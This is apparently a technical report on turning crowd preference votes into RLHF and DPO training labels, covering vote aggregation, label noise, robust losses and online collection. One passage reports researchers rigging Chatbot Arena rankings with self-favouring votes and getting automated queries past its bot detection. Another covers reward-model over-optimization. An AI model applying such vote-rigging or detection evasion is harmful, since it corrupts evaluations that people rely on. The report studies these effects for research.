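Standard Dawid-Skene treats all pairs as equally hard. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares it with GLAD, which gives each rater a single ability score and each item a single difficulty score. GLAD would suit a set like Teikari's, where a few hard questions probably caused most of the wrong majority votes. But it assumes that errors are symmetric, so it can't describe a rater who leans toward one answer.

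The method for combining votes matters most when raters often disagree. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), raters comparing pairs of texts agreed only modestly. Majority voting and Dawid-Skene produced labels that agreed moderately strongly with each other.

### Early stopping

Further votes on an easy pair are mostly wasted once several reliable people have agreed. Rapidata's *Early Stopping* describes a rule that stops collection when the estimated probability of one answer passes a threshold such as 99%. In its example, four people with scores of 0.3, 0.8486, 0.4469 and 0.4911 all say that a picture shows a dog, and the reported confidence is 0.9943.

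Converting each score into accuracy and multiplying the odds gives the same result:

| Score | Implied accuracy | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3000 | 65.0% | 1.857 |
| 0.8486 | 92.4% | 12.210 |
| 0.4469 | 72.3% | 2.616 |
| 0.4911 | 74.6% | 2.930 |

The product of the odds is 173.8, and 173.8 / 174.8 = 0.9943. The match to four decimal places makes it very likely that Rapidata uses this formula or an equivalent one.

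The rule saves the most votes when raters have high scores. Agreement among the three raters with scores of 0.36 to 0.45 in the older book example would give a confidence of only 92.7%, compared with 99.95% for the three with scores of 0.83 to 0.87 in the newer one.

The calculation assumes that a right answer exists and that raters miss it only by mistake. On a question of taste, the result can be badly misleading. Suppose 60% of the public prefers image A and 40% image B. The first four raters will all choose A 13.0% of the time and all choose B 2.6% of the time, so when all four agree, they have picked the less popular image 16.5% of the time. With the scores from the dog example, the formula would still give 99.4% confidence.

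Collecting votes until one image has a clear lead doesn't fix the confidence figure. If the public is split 60 to 40, all raters have the same score, and voting stops when one image leads by four, the less popular image wins 16.5% of the time. The rule needs about 13 votes on average, and a fixed sample of 13 would pick the less popular image 23% of the time, so early stopping is an efficient way to find the more popular one. But the confidence figure is far too high, and early stopping distorts the vote share, because a pair that stops at 4 to 0 looks unanimous. Rapidata recommends early stopping only for questions with a clear correct answer, when the developer doesn't need the distribution of votes.

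The company also offers a rule based on a simple count. A developer might ask for up to ten votes and stop when seven agree or neither option can still reach seven. For the 60 to 40 pair, image A reaches seven 38% of the time, image B 5%, and neither 56%. This rule also picks some wrong winners, but it often leaves a divided pair without a winner, which is more accurate than declaring one with 99% confidence.

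### Disagreement is not proof of error

These methods all treat at least some disagreement as error. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, standard RLHF assumes that each person has a preference, that the task captures it and that combining votes recovers a true signal. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a similar assumption, that each pair has a fixed probability of one answer winning and disagreement is noise around it. Treating disagreement as error works when there is a correct answer, as in counting ducks, but it can erase real differences in taste.

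Suppose 60% of raters prefer photographs and 40% prefer illustrations, and a developer shows every rater 20 pairs, each with one photograph and one illustration. A filter that removes anyone who disagrees with the majority on more than half the pairs would remove everyone who prefers illustrations. The remaining raters would agree perfectly and the data would look cleaner, even though nobody had made a mistake.

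Zhao, Rush and Goyal conclude that careless votes often cannot be distinguished from honest disagreement. On some measures, the four careful students in their study agreed less than they would have by chance, so filtering by agreement could have removed any of them.

The researchers suggest comparing people's overall rankings of the models instead of their individual votes, because two people may disagree about one answer but still agree about which model is generally better. This could work for someone who votes hundreds of times, but three votes from an app user are too few to produce a meaningful ranking. The researchers also suggest asking people to explain their choices, which would take too long in an app.

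Some bad votes are deliberate. Zhao, Rush and Goyal simulated a developer that recognizes its own chatbot's answers and always votes for them. When such votes made up 10% of the data, each of the three models they tested rose at least four places in the rankings. They also got 100 automated queries past the bot detection on Chatbot Arena's live site, voting "tie" each time to avoid distorting the site's rankings. This attack would be harder in an app where raters can't write the prompts or choose which pairs they see.

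For questions of taste, a developer can use gold tasks with factual answers to check attention, then give everyone who passes an equal vote. Weighting votes by reliability score would give more influence to the tastes of people who do well on the gold tasks. If a poor translation made those tasks harder in Arabic, for example, Arabic speakers' preferences would count for less.

### Estimating attention without gold answers

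Employers often have an expert redo some of an annotator's work and compare the answers. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that this works poorly for preferences, because careful annotators disagree with experts too. They model an annotator who judges a share $\eta$ of the pairs carefully and answers the rest at random.

If the public is split 60 to 40, two careful people agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while someone tapping at random agrees with the expert 50% of the time. Telling these rates apart with reasonable confidence would take about 2,500 checks.

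Liu, Wang and colleagues propose checking whether annotators agree with themselves, which means giving them some of the same pairs again. If people's preferences don't change between the two showings, they give the same answer both times with probability:

$$P(\text{same answer}) = \eta^2 + \frac{1-\eta^2}{2} = \frac{1+\eta^2}{2}$$

A fully attentive person always repeats the answer, one who pays attention half the time repeats it 62.5% of the time, and a random tapper 50%. This separates careful people from random tappers with far fewer checks, and it doesn't penalize unusual tastes. But people may remember their first answer or change their minds about a close pair. Someone who always taps the brighter picture would also get a perfect result.

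Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a method for chatbot users, who write their own prompts and can't be asked to judge the same answers repeatedly. Each user sees one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while careless ones choose it about half the time. If attentive users choose it with probability $\mu$, then a user with attentiveness $\eta$ chooses it with probability:

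$$P(\text{stronger model wins}) = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

If $\mu$ is 0.9 and a user chooses the stronger model 70% of the time, $\eta$ is 0.5. Cai and Li apply a two-step procedure similar to Dawid-Skene's to estimate how attentiveness varies across users, and use the result to improve the estimate for each user.

The votes alone can't separate $\mu$ from $\eta$. A fully attentive user with $\mu = 0.6$ and a mostly careless one ($\eta = 0.2$) with $\mu = 1$ would each choose the stronger model 60% of the time. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few dozen pairs to estimate $\mu$, so the method still needs some trusted answers, though far fewer than testing every user separately would require.

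The researchers tested the method with 400 simulated users who gave 50 votes each. A reward model supplied the attentive votes, and the rest were random. After they removed the 20% of users who seemed least attentive, models trained with DPO performed better. In one setup, the win rate against the original model rose from 58% to 64%. When both answers came from the same model, filtering made no difference, because attentive and careless users looked alike.

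The simulation left out the hardest case, a careful user who prefers the weaker model. Some people like its shorter answers or plainer style, and the method would classify them as careless. The method also assumes that a user is equally attentive on every prompt, although Cai and Li acknowledge that people may read long answers less carefully.

Fifty votes per person is also far more than most app users give in one job. With three votes, the estimate of $\eta$ for one person is close to useless. A developer can still measure how attentive the crowd is overall by giving each person one gold task and pooling the results. Suppose 91.6% of those answers are right and all the errors come from guessing. Then about 17% of votes are guesses, and if an image gets 70% of the votes on a question of taste, about 74% of the attentive raters chose it.

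## Turning votes into training labels, and what noise does to RLHF and DPO

If fifteen raters all choose the same image, the developer can record it as the winner. If ten raters split, with seven choosing image A and three choosing image B, the developer can record A as the winner, keep the split in some form, or leave the pair out of training.

### Four ways to use a 7–3 vote

Let $\Delta$ be the model's score for A minus its score for B. In DPO, an output's score is $\beta \log \rho$. Under Bradley-Terry, the model predicts that a share $\sigma(\Delta)$ of raters would pick A.

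A hard label records only that A won. A soft label of 0.7 divides the loss between the two outcomes in proportion to the votes. A margin, written $m$, keeps the hard label but requires A to lead by more before the loss becomes small:

$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -0.7\log\sigma(\Delta) - 0.3\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m)$$

The table shows the loss at three stages of training for a pair with a margin of 0.4. The margin is the difference between the two vote shares, so a unanimous pair would have a margin of 1.

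| Treatment | Model predicts 50% for A | 70% for A | 95% for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Soft label | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Hard label with margin | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Pair removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training pushes the model toward predicting that everyone prefers A. Adding a margin strengthens this push. With a soft label, the loss is lowest when the model predicts the raters' 70% preference for A, at $\Delta = \log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$, and rises again if the prediction goes higher.

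The soft loss is also the average of ten ordinary losses, seven with A as the winner and three with B. A developer who trains on every vote separately therefore gets the same result, but with ten times the computation. Training on one vote drawn at random gives the same loss on average. Kaufmann and colleagues trained on MultiPref this way, picking one of the four annotations on each pair to imitate typical RLHF data. With only one vote per pair, though, a developer can't tell which pairs were close.

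Ten votes give only a rough soft label. After a 7–3 vote, the true share of the public that prefers A could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%. Even if the public were evenly divided, ten votes would split at least this unevenly 34% of the time. These errors largely average out over many similar pairs.

If the question has a right answer, a 7–3 vote for A should not become a soft label of 0.7. Suppose raters are asked which picture shows three ducks, and each is independently right 70% of the time. The four-vote lead multiplies the odds for A by (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30, so A is right with 97% probability, and a hard label is close enough. On a question of taste, the same vote means that about 30% of people prefer B, and a hard label leaves out that information.

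Margins help most when a developer knows that some preferences are stronger than others. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes some developers who use the same margin for every pair and others who set it from annotators' ratings or a reward model's scores. A related loss multiplies $L_{\text{hard}}$ by $m$ instead, so a 7–3 pair would count 40% as much as a unanimous one.

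Their own method relies on judgments of which of two preferences is stronger. If A beats B more clearly than C beats D, training uses the model's current gap between C and D as the margin for A over B. It treats that margin as a fixed number, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing its preference between C and D.

Chittepu and colleagues tested two ways of choosing which preferences to compare, using scores that AI models had given to answers in a public dataset. Giving every preference equal weight produced the most accurate predictions of which answer won, about 8 percentage points better than the nearest existing method. Choosing at random, which gives strong preferences more weight, produced less accurate predictions but a model that wrote better answers. This suggests that accuracy matters less on close pairs than on clear ones, although the test involved no human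 raters.

A developer with several votes per pair wouldn't need to ask the extra question, since a 10–0 vote usually reflects a stronger preference than a 7–3 vote. Smaller differences between vote counts are unreliable. If 60% of the public prefers an image in one pair and 70% prefers an image in another, and each pair gets ten votes, the 60% image will get at least as many votes as the 70% image about 40% of the time.

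Removing split pairs is simple but distorts the remaining labels. Suppose the developer keeps only pairs on which at least eight of ten raters agree. If 70% of the public prefers A and 30% prefers B, the pair has a 38% chance of being kept with A as the winner and a 0.2% chance with B. Among such pairs that are kept, more than 99% of the labels would favor A.

A soft label is the best default for questions of taste. Removing a pair makes more sense when it has a known fault, such as a failed image or a mistranslated prompt.

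### What random flips do to a preference

Some labels are wrong because a rater tapped the wrong image or didn't look. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, model this by assuming that each label starts as a real preference and then flips with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the pair contains. If a share $P$ of people really prefer A, a label can name A in two ways. Either the person preferred A and the label didn't flip, or the person preferred B and it did:

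$$\tilde P = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)P$$

With $P = 0.7$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, only 62% of the labels favor A. The order is still right, but the score gap a model would learn shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49. The gap shrinks more for stronger preferences. A 99% preference becomes 79%, and its gap falls from 4.6 to 1.3. At this flip rate, even a unanimous preference would appear as 80%, and collecting more data would not change that.

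Random flips also increase the amount of data needed. In the 70% example, A's lead over an even split falls from 20 points to 12, which is $1 - 2\varepsilon = 0.6$ times its original size. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting the smaller lead equally well takes roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many:

| Flip rate | Data needed, compared with no flips |
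|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the same factor applies to their version of DPO. Their proof covers a simplified language model and gives an upper limit on the data needed, so it supports the general pattern more than the exact numbers.

This helps explain why cheap votes can be good value. In Teikari's test, 8.4% of answers on Rapidata and 2.0% on Prolific were wrong. If all those errors were random flips, a developer would need 1.44 times as many labels from Rapidata, or 1.09 times as many from Prolific, as from an error-free source. The equivalent of 1,000 error-free answers would cost about $6 on Rapidata and $82 on Prolific.

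### One vote on many pairs, or several votes on fewer

At $4 per 1,000 votes, $400 buys 100,000 votes. Suppose each vote matches the majority view 70% of the time and errors are independent. The developer could collect one vote on each of 100,000 pairs, or collect several votes per pair and take the majority, which gives more accurate labels on fewer pairs. The last column multiplies the number of pairs by $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ to estimate how many error-free pairs would be equally informative.

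| Votes per pair | Pairs | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Equivalent error-free pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 70.0% | 30,000 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 33,333 | 78.4% | 7,200 | 10,800 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 83.7% | 3,300 | 9,100 |
| 15 | 6,667 | 95.0% | 330 | 5,400 |

By this estimate, one vote per pair is best, even though 30,000 of the labels are wrong. Training on many pairs already averages out random errors, and a majority vote discards information by recording 3–2 and 5–0 wins identically. Soft labels would recover much of that information for the 20,000 pairs, but those pairs would still cover fewer prompts.

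The calculation treats the outputs as free. If generating two images costs 2 cents, the 100,000 pairs cost $2,400 including votes. For the same amount, the developer could generate 60,000 pairs and collect five votes on each, which would be worth about 27,000 error-free pairs instead of 16,000. Collecting several votes per pair is therefore better value when outputs are expensive compared with votes, as they may well be at 0.4 cents a vote.

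If the other 30% of votes come from people who prefer the other image, the labels on the 100,000 pairs reproduce a 70–30 split in preferences across similar pairs, and the minority labels aren't errors. Bradley-Terry was designed for this kind of data.

None of the studies discussed here compared the two options using the same number of human votes. The nearest evidence is about the quality of large datasets. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small starting set barely improved a reward model, while adding checked pairs improved it steadily. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 of the checked pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

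Fewer than 20 trained annotators did the human part of that work over about nine months. Each pair took them between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost 10 to 70 cents. At those prices, $400 would buy between about 570 and 4,000 pairs, while the same money would buy five app votes on each of 20,000 pairs. The result shows that a larger dataset isn't necessarily more useful, contrary to what the simple calculation implies. It doesn't show that five votes are better than one, because the checking involved much more than collecting repeat votes.

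The choice of pairs may matter as much as the number of votes. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that a limited budget was better spent on pairs to which a reward model gave similar scores. However, a simulated judge supplied the labels, and the study assumed that every pair cost the same to label, although people find close pairs harder to judge.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), on the other hand, models label accuracy as depending on raters' ability multiplied by the spread in quality among the outputs. Doubling the square of that product from 2 to 4 raises accuracy from 72.5% to 77.8%, whether the improvement comes from better raters or more varied outputs. A model can learn more from close pairs, but only if the votes on them are accurate enough, so it makes sense to collect extra votes on those pairs.

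### A shared bias gets stronger with more data

Extra data makes up for random flips, but not for a mistake that most raters share. In the bicycle example, 60% of raters choose the broken bicycle because its picture is brighter. The flip rate on such pairs is 0.6, so $1 - 2\varepsilon$ is negative, and the model learns the opposite of the correct preference. Extra votes on these pairs only add evidence that raters prefer brighter pictures.

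In RLHF, the image model may then earn a high reward by making its pictures brighter without fixing the wheels. DPO raises the probability of the brighter pictures directly.

An average error rate can hide this problem. Suppose 80% of pairs have a flip rate of 10% and the other 20% have a flip rate of 60%. The average is 20%, so under the rule above we would collect 2.8 times as much data. That would more than make up for the flips in the larger group, but it would only reinforce the bias in the smaller one.

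### Losses that allow for noise

Developers can also adjust the loss. Conservative DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues credit to a 2023 proposal by Mitchell, treats every label as correct with probability $1 - \varepsilon$. Here $\Delta$ is the scaled gap between the labeled winner and loser, and $\ell(\Delta) = -\log\sigma(\Delta)$ is the standard DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{conservative}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)$$

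This is a soft label with the same value for every pair. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a pair with a 15–0 vote and a pair with an 8–7 vote both get a label of 0.8. The loss stops the model from becoming too confident in any one label, but it doesn't undo the flips. In the earlier example, where flips reduced a 70% preference to 62%, conservative DPO would reduce it further to 57%.

Chowdhury and colleagues designed robust DPO to remove the effect of the flips. It subtracts the loss for the opposite label instead of adding it, and then rescales:

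$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Suppose the correct loss on a pair is $\ell(\Delta)$. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, the label is correct and training uses the formula as written. With probability $\varepsilon$, the label is flipped and $\Delta$ changes sign. Averaging the two cases gives:

$$\frac{\big[(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2\big]\,\ell(\Delta) + \big[\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon) - \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\big]\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(\Delta)$$

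The second bracket is zero, and the first equals $1-2\varepsilon$, so the average is exactly the loss on clean labels. For example, if $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and $\Delta$ is 2, the clean loss is 0.13. The robust loss is −0.54 when the label is correct and 2.79 when it is flipped, and their average, weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, is 0.13.

The correction works only on average. At the start of training, each pair has a weight of 0.5 in the standard DPO update. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, conservative DPO lowers that weight to 0.3 and robust DPO raises it to 0.83. Robust DPO therefore learns faster from correct labels but also moves further in the wrong direction on flipped ones. With one label per pair, a model that memorizes individual pairs can keep lowering the robust loss, even below zero, by widening the gap without limit.

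Both methods use one flip rate for the whole dataset. Chowdhury and colleagues assume the developer knows this rate, though in practice they choose it by trying several values and checking the results. If the true rate is 10% but the developer sets it to 20%, robust DPO inflates a 70% preference to 77%.

Raters make more mistakes on close or confusing pairs, so a single error rate is unrealistic even if it matches the average. The table shows what a model would learn if a developer set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 for a mixed dataset and the model fitted the labels on many similar pairs.

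| Kind of pair | True preference | Actual flip rate | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 95% | 5% | 91% | 74% | No upper limit |
| Typical | 70% | 20% | 62% | 57% | 70% |
| Confusing | 70% | 35% | 56% | 54% | 60% |
| Misleading | 70% | 60% | 46% | 48% | 43% |

Robust DPO corrects typical pairs by the right amount, obvious pairs too much, and confusing pairs too little. On misleading pairs, where the labels already reverse the preference, it strengthens the reversal. Gold tasks can help a developer estimate the average flip rate, but that doesn't justify applying the average to every pair.

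Other methods give each pair, or each part of an answer, its own weight. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) found DPO vulnerable to flipped pairs and introduced Dr. DPO, which adjusts how much each pair counts. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) weights individual tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. If the rejected answer's token is unexpectedly probable compared with the chosen answer's, PORT takes this as a sign of a bad label and gives that position less weight. Both methods use the model's behavior to judge the labels, so they may also discount correct labels that disagree with the model's predictions.

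### Experiments with flipped labels

The standard early experiment is *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which used DPO to train small models to summarize Reddit posts and hold helpful conversations. The researchers took the "correct" preferences from a larger reward model and corrupted between 5% and 50% of them. They then used the same reward model to measure how often the trained model beat its starting version.

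The experiments tested three kinds of noise. One flipped labels at random, another made errors more likely on close pairs, and the third added random errors to the reward model's scores. At the same error rate, all three did similar damage.

Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points, but above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, but with completely random labels the model became worse than it was before training.

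Removing uncertain pairs helped with the two kinds of noise that mostly affected close pairs. A confidence threshold of 80% consistently improved results even though it removed more than half the data, while a threshold of 99% removed too much. Filtering didn't help against random flips, which affected clear and close pairs equally.

These filtering results are probably too optimistic, because Gao and colleagues calculated confidence with the same reward model that defined the correct answers, and no developer has such a model. Developers can use vote counts instead. If several people judge each pair, a random error usually shows up as a minority vote, so vote counts can even catch flips that Gao and colleagues' filter missed.

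Flips still hurt DPO in newer tests on larger models. In *TLRS-DPO*, Ji and Wan (2026) flipped 20% of the training labels and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of how well models follow instructions. Standard DPO's win rate fell by 8.7%. Two existing methods that adjust training token by token fell by 5.4% and 4.1%, and their own method fell by 2.9%. Ji and Wan didn't test whether 2.8 times as much data would have restored standard DPO's performance.

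Zhu and colleagues flipped 20%, 30% and 40% of the labels in a dataset about harmless answers, with GPT as the judge. DPO's win rate fell from 59.3% to 56.8% to 53.4%, while their method's fell from 68.5% to 67.6% to 65.9%. They also compared the different losses on AlpacaFarm, a simulated test of learning from feedback, with 30% of labels flipped:

| Method | Win rate, LLaMA2-7B | Win rate, Qwen3-4B |
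|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56.8% | 46.3% |
| Conservative DPO | 60.5% | 46.9% |
| Robust DPO | 62.1% | 50.4% |
| PORT | 67.6% | 53.6% |

Robust DPO did better than conservative DPO on both models, as the theory predicts for random flips. But random flips are the easiest case for these methods. When Zhu and colleagues kept the noise at 40% but made errors more likely on close pairs, standard DPO did about as well as before. Dr. DPO and PORT still helped, but less than they had with random flips. Dr. DPO's win rate fell from 61.8% to 58.5% and PORT's from 65.9% to 62.5%.

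Token-by-token corrections are also of little direct use for diffusion models, because these models don't generate images as a sequence of tokens.

### Reward models and DPO under the same noise

Chowdhury and colleagues used both DPO and RLHF to train GPT-2-large, an old and small language model, to finish movie reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the correct preferences for 10,000 training pairs, and the researchers then flipped 40% of those preferences. The same classifier scored the results from 0 to 1. For RLHF, they trained a reward model on the pairs and then trained the language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

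| Training labels and loss | DPO | Reward model and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, standard loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, standard loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, conservative loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, robust loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Flipped labels hurt RLHF more than DPO here, but the difference isn't reliable. The standard DPO model scored 0.93 after 200 training steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 after 600, so stopping at 400 would have put it behind RLHF. The task is also unusually easy, because one simple property determines the right answer.

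The conservative loss helped RLHF but hurt DPO. It also did worse than standard DPO when Chowdhury and colleagues used it on real dialogue data, but it improved both models in Zhu and colleagues' AlpacaFarm test. Developers therefore can't assume conservative DPO is a safe choice, and should compare it with standard DPO on held-out pairs with reliable labels.

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a better reward model improves the final model. They corrupted training labels at rates that varied by item, and designed a method that ignores labels that conflict with those on similar answers. On a safety dataset, the method cut the squared error of a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B by 24%, from 0.087 to 0.066. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with the better reward model instead of the worse one, its safety score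 on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, rose only from 0.727 to 0.745. On another test, it rose from 0.217 to 0.268.

Their method relies on correct labels being more consistent than wrong ones. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if the errors follow a pattern that looks like a real preference, as they would if most raters favored brighter pictures. None of these experiments simulated such a bias, and none used votes from mobile apps.

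### How many labels in public datasets are wrong

Papers on noisy preferences often cite an error rate of 20% to 40%. Gao and colleagues give that range, but only one of the figures they cite for it is for human raters. In MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, 19% to 37% of crowdworkers' preferences were "noisy". The other figures are for AI judges and reward models.

Gao and colleagues define a noisy preference as one that disagrees with a reference, such as an expert's choice. That definition is reasonable if the question has a right answer that the expert knows, but on a question of taste it counts ordinary disagreement as error.

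If a share $p$ of careful people prefer one of two answers, two careful people chosen at random disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. A question that divides people 89 to 11 produces 20% disagreement, and one that divides them 76 to 24 produces 36%. Honest differences in taste could therefore account for nearly the whole range from MT-Bench. The crowdworkers may still have made mistakes, but we can't separate mistakes from differences in taste using these figures.

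Pan and colleagues estimated error rates with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions:

| Dataset | Who labeled it | Share of labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The two highest figures can't be rates of random flips. If 47.8% of SHP's labels had flipped at random, even a perfect model could match only 52.2% of them. But Gao and colleagues list a reward model that disagreed with only 26.3% of SHP's labels, which means it matched 73.7%. If 39.0% of HH-RLHF's labels had flipped at random, the limit would be 61.0%, but AI judges matched about 70% of the labels in its helpful and harmless data.

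The estimates may be so high because Pan and colleagues used a separate label for each answer instead of comparing two answers. HH-RLHF has about 161,000 training pairs, and their analysis covers 321,600 items, which suggests they split each pair into a "good" answer and a "bad" one. An excellent answer that narrowly lost to a better one would then count as bad, and Cleanlab could flag it even though the original comparison was correct. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback don't have this problem because annotators scored each answer separately.

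A low figure doesn't prove the labels are good either. If nearly all annotators prefer longer answers, a model will learn to predict that the longer answer wins, and few labels will conflict with its predictions. The labels most likely to look wrong would come from the few annotators who read closely and preferred a better, shorter answer.

For training, whether labels differ because of disagreement or error matters more than how often they differ. Zhu and colleagues show that if labels vary exactly as much as Bradley-Terry predicts, reweighting them has no benefit, because standard DPO already allows for that variation. A developer who treats a 30% minority as a 30% flip rate and applies robust DPO would turn a real 70–30 preference into (0.7 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 100%, and train the model as if everyone agreed with the majority.

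## Collecting new preferences while a model trains

Labels describe the outputs raters saw, but training changes what the model produces. Suppose an image model often merges bicycle wheels with the frame, and a developer collects 10,000 labeled pairs of its images and trains on them. The new version draws the wheels correctly but often leaves out the pedals. Few of the old pairs show a bicycle without pedals, so the labels contain almost no evidence about the new mistake.

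### Why old pairs lose value

In DPO, a pair has less effect once the model has learned from it. Its weight in each update, $\sigma(-\Delta)$, falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.018 once the scaled gap $\Delta$ reaches 4. Further passes over the same pairs mostly strengthen preferences that the model already has.

In RLHF, the reward model has to score outputs unlike the ones it was trained on. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a series of summarizers against one reward model, with KL penalties from strong to weak, and had people compare the results with human-written summaries. The summarizers that stayed close to the starting model improved. Weakening the penalty further led to over-optimization, in which people liked the summaries less although the reward model predicted they would like them more. At the weakest penalties,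 the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

Simpler measures also lose accuracy as outputs change. ROUGE counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary. It agreed with people on about 57% of pairs from models trained only to imitate written summaries, but on about 50% of pairs from the model trained on feedback, no better than chance. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model still agreed with people on 62% of those pairs.

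It is hard to say how long a reward model stays useful. Rapidata's *Online RLHF* puts it at a few hundred training steps but cites no measurement. It must depend on how fast training changes the model, which the developer partly controls through the KL penalty. People's preferences also change over time, which Lambert considers a problem for labels collected once and reused.

### One round, step by step

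A developer can keep labels current by collecting them in rounds. A round for the bicycle model might start with the latest version making four images for each of 2,000 prompts. Adding outputs from other sources gives the reward model a wider range of quality to learn from. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, used summaries from the current model, the initial model, other models and people.

The developer then chooses which images to pair. Two random images per prompt give a fair sample of what the model now produces. Pairing the image the reward model scores highest with a random one is a better test for over-optimization, because if raters often prefer the random image, the reward model's scores are no longer reliable. Ten votes on each of 2,000 pairs come to 20,000 votes, which cost $80 at Rapidata's starting price and take four minutes at 5,000 votes a minute.

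Next, the developer updates the reward model or runs DPO. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) retrained their reward model 19 times during one run, each time on all the labels they had so far. Training only on the new pairs would be quicker, but the reward model could forget what it learned from the old pairs, and the merged wheels might return.

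With DPO, the developer also has to pick a reference model for the new round. Using the latest version lets the model move a little further from the original every round, with no limit on the total distance. Keeping the original limits that distance but leaves later rounds less room to change the model.

Before the next round, people compare the new version with the old one on prompts outside the training set. Rapidata recommends that people evaluate every checkpoint, or saved copy of the model. With one label on each of 300 prompts, a new version that wins 56% of the time is about two standard errors above an even split. At ten votes per label, that test costs $12. If the new version no longer wins, the developer should look at its outputs before buying another round.

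### One-off data, batches and live collection

Collecting labels in rounds is a compromise between collecting them all at once and live collection, where people vote on a model's new outputs while it is still training.

| | One-off dataset | Repeated batches | Live collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that raters see | From before training | From the start of each round | From the current step or a few steps earlier |
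| Delay | One wait before training | One wait per round | A wait at every step, unless training continues while votes arrive |
| Cost | Votes | Votes, plus evaluation and retraining each round | Votes, plus complex software and possibly idle processors |
| Quality control | The developer can check all labels first | The developer can check each batch first | Training may use bad votes before anyone notices |

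When a batch took weeks, developers had a strong reason to collect all their preferences at once, but app votes arrive quickly enough to weaken that reason. A developer with a budget of 100,000 votes could split them into five batches and wait about four minutes for each, or about nine at the slower rate of 2,300 votes a minute. Five batches would keep the labels fairly fresh and still leave time to check them.

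Live votes may also cost more than the usual $4 per 1,000. Rapidata calls getting answers within seconds a premium feature, and its website doesn't list a price for it.

### How OpenAI moved from live labels to batches

Ziegler and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, tried live collection in 2019 with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Labelers from the data company Scale AI saw four outputs and picked the best. The researchers wanted labels to keep pace with training, so they set a minimum number for each point in the run:

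$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N_\pi}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of labels before training starts, $N$ is the final number, and $n$ is how many of the run's $N_\pi$ = 2 million outputs the model has produced. Training paused whenever the number of labels fell behind schedule. Most labels are due early in the run, with fewer due as it goes on. For example, if $N_0$ were 10,000 and $N$ were 60,000, the developer would need 47,500 labels by the halfway point.

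On two simple tasks, continuing a story in a happy style or a descriptive one, people liked the models trained on live and one-off labels about equally, with 5,000 labels each. On summarization, with 60,000 labels each, people preferred the live model's summaries for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit without explaining the difference.) This advantage is uncertain because results varied a lot between runs. On Reddit posts, for example, the live model with 60,000 labels beat the one with 30,000 only 40% of the time.

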